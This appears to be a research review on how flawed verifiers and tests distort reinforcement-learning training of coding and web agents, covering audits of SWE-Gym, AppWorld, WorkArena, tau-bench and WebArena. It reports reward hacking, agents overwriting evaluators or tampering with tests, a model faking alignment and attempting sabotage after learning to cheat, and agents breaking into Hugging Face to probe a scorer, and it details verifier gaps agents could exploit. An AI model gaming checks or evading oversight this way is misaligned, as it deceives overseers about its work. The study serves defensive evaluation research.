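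Two language models rated every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests. Where either model suspected that an assertion might reject a correct patch, agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed in that detail, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), a test rejected such an alternative. Among the patches from a 9-billion-parameter model that passed the tests on audited tasks, at least 26.1% were wrong. This figure includes only patches that broke behaviour the original code had right, with a program demonstrating each case, so it leaves out incomplete repairs. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. Both agreed that 33 of 45 suspect assertions went beyond the task. Of 15 false passes, one researcher confirmed 10 and the other 12. The exact numbers therefore remain somewhat uncertain, because they rely on language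 models' judgments.

The study then examined how these errors affected GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts with mixed verdicts. In a training set of 512 tasks, the model had never solved 77 in eight attempts, and 57 of those 77 had a test that rejected correct patches. Nearly all the groups for these 57 tasks contained only fails, so the tasks supplied just 0.9% of the mixed groups. Another 85 tasks had the same kind of fault, but the model sometimes solved them, and they supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups.

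In one of these tasks, the issue asks for the data library pandas to warn users that it will stop supporting a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the exact wording of the original warning. In one group of eight runs, all eight added a warning. Two matched the original wording and passed, while four failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore reinforced the two matching runs over others whose repairs were equally good.

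Many developers drop tasks that the model never solves. This removes the tasks with the highest share of faulty tests but leaves the faulty ones that affect training. Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with their audit, with three training runs on each set of 512 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved after training.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
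|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other than training on the original tasks. This is direct evidence that mistakes in the tests hurt training, but the effect is modest next to the 55% fault rate in SWE-Gym as a whole, partly because only about 28% of the original training tasks were faulty. Scores from individual runs also overlap on each benchmark, and the audited set contained more hard tasks that the model could learn to solve, so the gain may not come only from removing wrong verdicts.

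### Rewriting the request to fit the tests

Zhang and colleagues mostly removed faulty tasks, but for some they kept the test and added the missing requirements to the issue description. The model then passed those tasks 2.1 more times out of eight on average. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven, because the model could already write the code but lacked a detail that only the test contained.

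KAT-Coder's developers do this for their whole collection. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, they discard the raw issue text as unreliable and generate a new description in three parts:

1. a statement of the problem, based mainly on the reference solution
2. a list of requirements, derived mainly from the tests
3. the interfaces that the patch must respect, inferred from both.

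They then remove tasks whose descriptions are still unclear or inconsistent. The method helps training because, when the description gives the required name or message, a correct patch no longer depends on a lucky guess, and GRPO stops rewarding such guesses.

But rewriting the task description makes it match the verifier, and the user may have wanted something else. Suppose the export test accepts only an empty cell for a missing postcode, and the description is rewritten to require one. A patch that writes a dash now breaks a written rule, so an auditor comparing the description with the test would find nothing wrong. The owner would still be happy with either a dash or an empty cell, so by her standard the test still wrongly fails the patch.

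False passes are even less affected, because if the test never counts the sales, a list of requirements derived from it won't include the requirement that every sale appear. A description based on a faulty test can also turn the fault into an instruction. The LessWrong post describes a test in the software project flipt in which "is not one of" behaves exactly like "is one of". If a model derived the requirements from that test, it could include the bug as a requirement.

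Rewritten tasks also give an agent less practice with the requests people actually make. SWE-Bench Pro already adds requirements to its issues, and the LessWrong post criticizes these for often describing details of the reference solution that no test checks. An agent trained on such descriptions learns to follow a detailed specification. The shop owner's message is only one sentence long, so the agent has to work out from the accountant's import script, or by asking her, that no sale may go missing.

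## What checks of an application's final data fail to notice

Tests can check a coding agent's patch by running it, but when a shop owner asks an agent to refund $20 on order 123, the result is a changed record in the shop's database, so the verifier has to check the saved data. Developers usually reset the application to a known state, let the agent work, and then compare the saved data with what the task should have produced. If the owner only asks how many orders came in last month, no data should change, so the verifier compares the text of the agent's answer with a reference answer.

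*WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum, uses both kinds of check. For tasks that change something, a small program fetches the relevant record or page element after the run and compares it with the expected value.

A correct run leaves order 123 with a $20 refund and changes nothing else. In program specifications, the first requirement is the postcondition and the second is the frame condition. The frame condition is harder to check because it covers everything in the application that the task doesn't mention. Suppose the first refund call times out after the shop's server has processed it, and the agent sends it again. A check that only looks for a $20 refund on order 123 passes the run, even though the owner has paid the refund twice.

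### Planting errors in correct runs

In an audit from autumn 2026, Abrich tested how well the verifiers of two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, enforce these conditions. AppWorld agents operate simulated apps through function calls, while WorkArena agents use a browser to work in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage requests and records. The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks (16 templates with three variants each) and 39 WorkArena tasks from 13 templates.

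The method comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers insert faults into a working program to see whether its tests detect them. Here a correct run takes the place of the program, and the verifier takes the place of the tests:

1. Abrich starts with the benchmark's reference solution and confirms that the verifier passes it.
2. He edits it by hand. An edit may leave out some of the work, change a requested value, repeat the last write (an action that changes stored data), or fill in a field that the task never mentions.
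3. His software executes the edited run from a fresh start, using the benchmark's normal actions.
4. A separate program inspects the saved data for the planted error.
5. The verifier grades the run. A pass counts as a confirmed false pass only if step 4 established the wrong effect.

Step 4 is necessary because some edits are harmless. For example, liking a song twice may leave the same data as liking it once. For AppWorld, the separate program compares the number of writes to each database table with the number in the correct run. For WorkArena's extra fields, it reads the saved record and compares the field values.

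### The fourth payment request

In one AppWorld task, the agent must send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't yet paid for a shared dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich's edit repeats the last one, so one coworker receives two requests and two notifications.

AppWorld's tests check which tables changed and whether older requests are still intact. They then put the new requests into a dictionary that pairs each receiver with an amount. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each owe $25, and Chloe gets two requests. A dictionary can hold only one entry for Chloe, so the four requests become

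`{Ana: 25, Ben: 25, Chloe: 25}`

This matches the expected dictionary exactly, so the run passes. No test counts the requests. A second template, in which the agent adds songs to a queue, has the same gap because its tests compare the songs as a set, which ignores repeats.

The table gives the results for all the edits. The last row is for cases where a verifier graded a correct run for a task that differed in one parameter, such as the amount or the recipient.

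| Planted error | AppWorld runs | Confirmed false passes | WorkArena runs | Confirmed false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Correct run for a similar task | 43 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

In AppWorld, 39 of the 48 runs with a repeated write passed. In 33 of them, the repeat added no write that the separate program could count, so these passes remain unconfirmed. The other six passes came from the three variants of the payment task and the three variants of the song task. In three more templates, the repeat added data and the tests rejected it, so some of AppWorld's tests already catch this error.

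Both verifiers reliably checked the requested change itself. Nine WorkArena runs passed even though the agent skipped a field, but that field already defaulted to the requested value, so the saved record was correct.

### A warning flag that disappears

WorkArena includes a check for unrequested changes. When a form opens, a script on the page monitors the fields outside the task and sets a warning flag if one of them changes. The verifier gives a reward of 0 if it finds the flag. However, the script stores the flag in the page, so the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page.

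Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with one correct run and one that also filled in an extra field. Thirty-six pairs were complete and valid, and in all of them the verifier passed both runs when it ran once after submission. In another 27, the hardware form gave each copy of the task a new serial number, which invalidated the comparison. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden or locked.

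BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena's tasks, calls the verifier after each of the agent's steps. An agent that fills in the last field and submits the form in one step gets only one check after submission. An agent that takes one action per step also gets checks while the form is open. Abrich tested this second case with 12 extra fields. The verifier caught all 12 when they were filled in first, and all four drop-downs when they were filled in last. It gave full reward to all eight runs that filled in a text field or a link to another record last.

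This probably happens because the browser reports a new drop-down choice immediately but reports new text only when the cursor leaves the field. If the agent fills in a text field last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the new page then erases the flag.

### The repairs

For AppWorld, Abrich added one assertion to a copy of each template's tests. The assertion for the payment template requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, so a run that sends four requests for three coworkers now fails. The changed tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

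Abrich checked whether the new assertions also reject other valid solutions by regrading 13 earlier runs by Claude and GPT agents that had passed the original tests. The assertions rejected none of them. In one of these runs, the agent had also started playing music while adding songs to the queue. Both versions of the tests accepted that run, so the assertion that counts songs catches only the error he wrote it to catch.

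For WorkArena, he stored the flag outside the page. The changed verifier rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

These repairs are in his own copies of the verifiers. He reported both faults to the benchmarks' authors on 26 August 2026, and he mentions no fix to the official versions in his paper.

### Why the duplicate earns the maximum reward

The payment template supplies three of the 90 tasks in AppWorld's released training set. Abrich examined three published methods that report training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of this set:

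- Pu and colleagues, in their work on outcome-only rewards, give 1 if every test passes.
- Entropy-Preserving RL, by Petrenko and colleagues, gives the share of tests that pass.
- ProCredit, by Ma and colleagues, rewards a run in which every test passes and adds a bonus for progress, based on how many of the initially failing tests now pass.

Both the correct run and the duplicate pass all four of the payment task's tests. Each of these rewards depends only on the test results, so both runs earn the maximum.

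Under GRPO, a group of eight runs might contain five correct runs, one duplicate and two failed runs. With the original payment tests, all six passing runs get an advantage of about +0.58, so training favors the duplicate over the failed runs as strongly as it favors the correct ones. These tests therefore don't discourage an agent that already sends requests twice. A habit of repeating unclear calls could even spread if it helps the agent on other tasks, because the payment tests don't penalize it. With the added assertion, the duplicate would get −1.29 and the correct runs +0.77.

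Agents sometimes send duplicate requests on their own. In AppWorld's published baseline results, 249 runs created a payment request, and 29 of those repeated the call with identical content. Six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, nine of them at least partly because a test required exactly one new request. These runs come from AppWorld's test tasks, so they don't show how often a model would duplicate a request on the affected training tasks.

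The song task isn't in the training set, but four published methods use the set that contains it to choose which model checkpoint to keep. All 36 false passes occurred on WorkArena's incident and change-request forms. Another group included these forms among the 24 tasks it used for training with GRPO, but it doesn't say whether it checked the forms after every step.

### How much the audit can show

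Abrich wrote all the edits by hand after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between 42 false passes for unrequested changes and none for missing work partly reflects where he looked. The counts also overstate the number of separate findings, because variants of a template nearly always received the same verdict. The six AppWorld duplicates amount to two faults, and the 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two forms.

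The audit therefore doesn't estimate how common such gaps are, even within these two benchmarks. It covers eight of the 30 templates in AppWorld's training set, and the only unrequested change Abrich tried there was repeating the last write. He didn't train a model, so it is unknown whether training would lead an agent to either gap. He founded a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. But he withdrew nine false passes from an earlier version after finding that his own software had overwritten a value the verifier expected.

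There is some evidence of the same weakness elsewhere. Abrich cites a preprint by Sun (2026), who altered the final data of valid runs in three benchmarks. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all changes outside the task in ToolSandbox. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which recommends checking data that the task should leave alone. The paper found that neither *WebArena* nor OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, met this criterion.

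### An agent that does nothing

A verifier could compare the whole database with the expected one instead of using separate assertions about side effects. *τ-bench* already grades its customer-service tasks this way. The comparison must ignore values that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and it needs several reference states if a task has several correct outcomes. It also has a weakness when the correct outcome is no change.

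In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable, in which case the expected final database is the same as the starting one. The task requires no particular text in the reply. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes even though the customer never gets an answer.

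Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that always does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. Requiring the reply to contain certain text doesn't always help, because the text can be as trivial as "4". An agent that prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

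If developers train on these tasks, an agent that stays silent gets the same reward as one that refuses and explains why, and more than one that tries to help but wrongly changes the booking. An agent that does nothing still fails the other airline tasks, which limits how far this could push a model toward inaction.

Two items on the checklist address the problem. Developers should choose expected outcomes that an agent can't reach through trivial actions, and they should report a trivial agent's score next to the real results. Zhu and colleagues don't report a fix by the developers of τ-bench, and it is unclear whether later releases reject these runs.

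### Correct answers in the wrong words

When a task asks for information, the application's saved data can't show whether the agent found it. *WebArena* therefore grades the text of the answer in three ways, which *WebChoreArena* (2025) also adopts. The strictest requires the answer to match a reference answer exactly. A looser check accepts any answer that contains the reference, and the loosest uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

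Exact matching rejects answers that any user would accept. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a task whose reference answer is only a phone number, so a sentence containing that number fails. In another task, "778 m" fails because the reference answer has no space.

Researchers first responded by loosening the checks. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 tasks for a smaller version called WebArena-Lite and corrected 39 of them, in some cases by replacing exact matches with looser checks. But looser checks accept more wrong answers. If a check only looks for the reference text somewhere in the answer, an agent can pass it by listing everything on the page. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a language model grading the answer accepted a travel time of 53 minutes when the reference was 63. They estimate that such faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4–5.2%.

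*WebArena Verified* instead requires agents to return their answers in a fixed structure and makes the comparison stricter. Its developers also audited all 812 tasks and corrected references and unclear instructions. The software normalises each value according to its type, as some verifiers of tool calls do. In an example from the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent reporting monthly order counts writes "Jan" for one month and "March" for another. The software converts both to full lowercase names before comparing them with the reference, so the answer passes without a language model having to judge it.

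The new structure also removes some false passes. In the original benchmark, an agent could pass some retrieval tasks by reaching the right page without reporting the data. The agent now has to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only opened a page.

According to the paper's abstract, the changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points, so the figure can't serve as an estimate of the original false-fail rate. Dong and colleagues (2026), whom Abrich cites, sampled 150 fails across five web and computer benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena, and found that 15.3% of those fails were wrong, but they did not audit passes.

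Many failures are still the agent's fault. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks. In the strongest setting examined, GPT-5.5 failed 102 runs, mostly because of problems such as endless scrolling, premature answers and unfinished work.

The repair was released separately, and researchers use both versions. *Web$hell* (2026) tests agents with the repaired verifier, while *Secure-CUA* (2026), from the same month, uses the original instructions and checks.

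The repaired version also has a new source of false fails. For tasks that change a website, the verifier checks the requests that the browser sent to the server. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can create a forum post by calling the site's programming interface directly. The post appears on the forum as the user asked, but the verifier fails the task because the browser never sent the expected request.

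## Whether agents learn the verifier's mistakes

The agent that passes 38% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks by doing nothing is a fixed script. Its score proves that the verifier has a gap. A model in training might never discover that doing nothing can earn a reward, or it might discover this and stop helping customers. How much verifier error a developer can tolerate depends on which outcome is more likely.

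The dispute is about *patterned errors*, wrong verdicts that depend on what the agent produces. Egashira and colleagues call these errors systematic. Their rate can change as the agent changes. Suppose 50 of the agent's first 100 export patches are wrong, 45 because they crash and 5 because they drop customers. The loose export test passes only the 5 that drop customers, so its false-pass rate is 10%. If the agent later writes 50 wrong patches and 40 of them drop customers, the rate rises to 80%.

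### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues studied the effects of patterned errors using a task with a perfect verifier, adding and subtracting decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one kind of error at a time to a copy of the verifier, then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on its verdicts for 500 steps. Throughout training, they compared those verdicts with the correct ones. The table gives the average share of 500 new problems that the models solved in a single attempt.

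| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false passes, 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false fails, 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
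| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and patterned false fails mostly caused a *delay*, in which the model learned more slowly but ended close to the level it would have reached with correct verdicts. A model can avoid a patterned false fail by dropping the habit that triggers it. When the checker rejected a common notation, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. OLMo with 50% random false fails was less clearly a case of delay, because it ended 13.5 points behind. Either 500 steps were too few for it to catch up or the errors lowered its final level.

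Patterned false passes did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were roughly right, the true score rose but levelled off too low, which is called a *plateau*. By about step 50 nearly every run passed, so most groups contained no fails and gave the algorithm nothing to compare. The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The word "python" caused a *collapse*, in which the true score falls, here to almost zero. The main experiments gave broadly similar results when repeated with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

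*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows a similar contrast between random errors and those of real verifiers on programming tasks. When the researchers flipped test verdicts at random, the best score during training was about 0.90 whether both error rates were 5% or 15%. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, they also used language models as verifiers, and the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier may have made more errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern of errors.

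### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Both words guaranteed a pass, so the verifier's rule can't explain why one was so much worse. The difference came from what else the models wrote with each word. After "Certainly", they usually did the arithmetic step by step, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote what looked like a program and made up its output without running it. Training reinforced this whole habit, and the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

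Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i) .$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would get from correct verdicts. In a group of eight with four correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three answers contain the trigger and two of them are correct, $C(t) = (1 + 1 - 1)/3 \approx +0.33$. If only one is correct, $C(t) \approx -0.33$. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average.

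The researchers then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase that earns a pass | Conditional advantage | Answers containing it before training (%) | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8 | 0.02 |
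| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare at the start, because the model learned them alongside correct arithmetic. Phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse only if they were common. One such phrase was "reason step by", which led the model to eventually repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with bad answers but half as common, and its use declined before it could cause a collapse.

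If coding agents behave the same way, the danger of the loose export test depends on how often the agent already drops customers when training starts. An agent that almost never does so would probably learn the correct repair first, while one that often does would regularly get rewarded for it.

### Why the initial error rate misled

Error rates measured before training would have been a poor guide to how much harm these verifiers did. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-fail rate started at nearly 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add filler that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, so the error only delayed them. The "python" checker started with a very low false-pass rate, but training with it ruined both models.

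Removing some of a checker's errors could even make the outcome worse. With a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, training plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that it covered only one side. The new checker passed strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse, and OLMo did much worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models toward consistently over- or underestimating. Youden's J, which combines the two error rates, can't capture this difference either.

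The effect of a mistake also depended on how consistently the verifier made it. When "python" earned a false pass half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. At 80%, training was much slower, but the models did not fully collapse. A flaky test that catches a bad patch on some runs may therefore be safer for training than one that never catches it.

When the researchers used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, performance improved late instead of plateauing. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse, and in most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

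These experiments show that patterned errors can do far more harm than random ones at similar rates. They give little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose triggers that a model could produce with a single word on any problem. Even so, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the same planted error had no effect on it.

### An audit that predicts which verifiers get exploited

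Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, argue that a developer can predict the kind of damage with a better measurement. They also needed a task with an exact answer, and chose explaining the decisions of a permission policy, a program that allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten facts, such as the tool and the user's role. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can find every smallest set of facts that settles a given decision.

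Suppose such a policy blocks the shop agent's $500 refund because the amount is over the limit and no manager has approved it. The exact verifier gives full marks to an explanation that cites only those two facts, and deducts marks for omitting either one or adding others. A simpler verifier might check only whether the cited facts settle the decision, so it would accept an explanation that lists all ten facts.

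The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and, in separate runs, against seven kinds of flawed verifier. They used the exact verifier to track the model's true score in every run. That score was 0.731 before this training. The table gives the results for six of the flawed types, with two values where the researchers repeated a run. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half.

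| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any facts that settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Penalises missing facts but not needless ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
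| Language model picks out the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored needless facts. In one run it went from citing about five facts to nearly nine. At the end of training, the score from the verifier that accepted any sufficient set of facts was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. With the verifier that checked one word, the model already got that word right, so in 137 of 150 steps all runs in the group had the same reward and the model learned nothing. Random misreading weakened learning, and the last two verifiers did no measurable harm.

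The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average. This did little damage because GRPO compares runs within a group, and the verifier still put them in nearly the right order. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their first set of runs with the formula

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u ,$$

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact training, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the group's rewards differ. The factor $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, an optimistic verifier would cost about 0.18 and a pessimistic one about 0.08.

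When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, hardware and models, the verifier that accepted any sufficient set did damage in all ten comparisons, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. The formula may help a developer choose the less risky of two verifiers, but it can't predict how much damage either one will do.

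The method can also miss mistakes that the auditor doesn't think to test for. Selection error is measured on a prepared set of explanations, and if the researchers hadn't thought to include padded ones, the same verifiers would have looked much safer. Computing selection error also requires the true scores, which nobody can compute exactly for most agent tasks.

The damage could also be hard to notice afterwards. On five real permission policies that the models had not trained on, one of the padding models had the highest overall score of all variants, because a model that cites nearly every fact rarely misses one that matters. Its padding showed up only in the separate figure for needless facts.

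### Mistakes that came with the tests

In both experiments the researchers designed the errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, which let some wrong programs through. A later extension adds about a hundred tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises, with either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward, and repeated each version five times.

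The version of the model trained with the original tests had a training reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the other version. On new exercises, where both versions were graded with the additional tests, it did only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that were false passes also did not grow over 400 steps. Zhang had fixed the margin and the main comparison before these runs, which makes the result more credible. In runs of 800 steps with two other small models, the share showed no growth either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

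About half of the false passes went to programs that were wrong. In the other cases the fault lay elsewhere, for example in an additional test that rejected correct code. Training preserved mistakes the models already made and did not add new ones. On most of the exercises where false passes persisted, the same wrong output had been at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs.

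The verifier errors here differ from those in the arithmetic experiments, which would explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In the arithmetic experiments, the word "python" earned a pass on every problem, so a model could reuse one habit. Each weak MBPP test accepts different wrong programs for one exercise, so learning to make that mistake doesn't help a model on the next. Even for the most persistent mistake, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.

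A developer should therefore ask whether one behaviour can earn false passes on many tasks. Dropping customers from the export probably can't, since it earns a false pass only where a test doesn't count them. Ending the conversation immediately earns a pass on more than a third of the airline tasks. The lost warning flag in WorkArena affects several fields on two kinds of form, and a model judge that accepts claims of success without checking them can give a false pass on almost any task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) reports that short, realistic bugs in verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code also create exploitable regions of false passes.

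Zhang's result is limited because the experiment used small models and short programs and could not reliably detect a true loss below about 1.5 points. The main model's score on new exercises with weak original tests rose 1.6 points less when the original tests had supplied the training reward. In a second model the difference was reversed, so it may be due to chance.

### Training on wrong reference answers

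A verifier that compares answers perfectly can still give wrong verdicts if its reference answers are wrong. In a 2025 paper on "spurious rewards", Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, which seemed to show that wrong reference answers hardly matter.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked at 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. After a fuller review with language models and manual checks, they removed the 16.4% of the data they judged correct, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were almost certainly wrong.

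Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers, scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model that earned its reward just for putting an answer in the required box. With random numbers as reference answers, it fell below its level before training. (A lucky match may be part of the reason, because a lone pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of almost +3.9.)

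The wrong answers were especially harmful because the model had written them itself before training. It could easily produce them again, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than when it trained on correct data. Training made it more confident in its old mistakes. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

Zhu and Kang then studied human errors. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of database questions with reference SQL queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks. They could revise their queries over several turns, so this experiment is the closest of these to an agent's work.

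The study refutes the claim that a model learns nearly as well from entirely wrong answers, at least for the dataset behind that claim. It also weakens the case for correcting rewards in the algorithm, because the forward correction of Cai and colleagues did not reliably help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates for the mathematics data.

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors mostly slow training. Wrong reference answers don't contradict this, because the errors they cause aren't random. A wrong reference answer fails every correct run at its task and passes every run that repeats the mistake. Zhu and Kang also criticise Lv and colleagues for using random errors that don't resemble those of real verifiers. That is a fair objection to applying the result, but it doesn't show that the measurement was wrong. The two papers' results are also closer than their conclusions.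 On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points when half the reference answers were wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost just under 4 when 40% of the questions had reversed verdicts.

"Destructive" is therefore a strong word for the effect of a few wrong answers. With 10% of answers wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points. Gupta and Joshi class such answers as errors a model can't exploit. The higher training reward suggests that the model did gain reward from them, but only one question at a time, which may be why the loss grew gradually without ending in a collapse.

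### Agents that can change the verifier

If the sandbox lets an agent alter the code that grades it, one exploit can earn a pass on every task, an option that a model answering arithmetic questions lacks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to tamper failed, and it went back to ordinary solutions for a while. By the end, it overwrote the evaluator in 99.9% of runs and solved 1.2% of the programming problems on the first attempt. A developer who checked only while the model was writing ordinary solutions would have seen nothing wrong.

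In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, also in the survey, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first imitated example runs, only 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of those six began tampering within 100 steps and did it so often that their true performance collapsed.

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. Zhang cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users, and attempt sabotage when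 it worked as a coding agent.

When the researchers' instructions presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but did not misbehave more widely. The wider misbehaviour thus seems to depend on the model treating cheating as forbidden. An agent that drops customers in an honest but careless patch has not learned to cheat in this sense, and Zhang makes the same point about the wrong MBPP programs. The researchers also gave the model knowledge of the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

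In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not prove that a faulty verifier in training caused the behaviour.

### A training run that could settle the dispute

Gupta and Joshi write that researchers have audited the verifiers of agent tasks but have not yet studied them in training. That is slightly too strong, since the study comparing original and audited SWE-Gym tasks trained a coding agent on both. But it measured how well the agents performed after training and did not track whether a particular false pass became more common during training.

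Evidence from other tasks is a poor substitute. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Verifiers' error rates can also change a lot as the models they check improve. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

The missing experiment would reward agents with a real verifier that has known gaps and grade the same runs with a trusted check that doesn't affect the reward. A second group of agents would train on a repaired verifier, to separate the effect of the gaps from changes that would happen anyway. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The results for patterned errors suggest also counting each kind of mistake separately, because a harmful kind can become more common while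 the average error rate falls.

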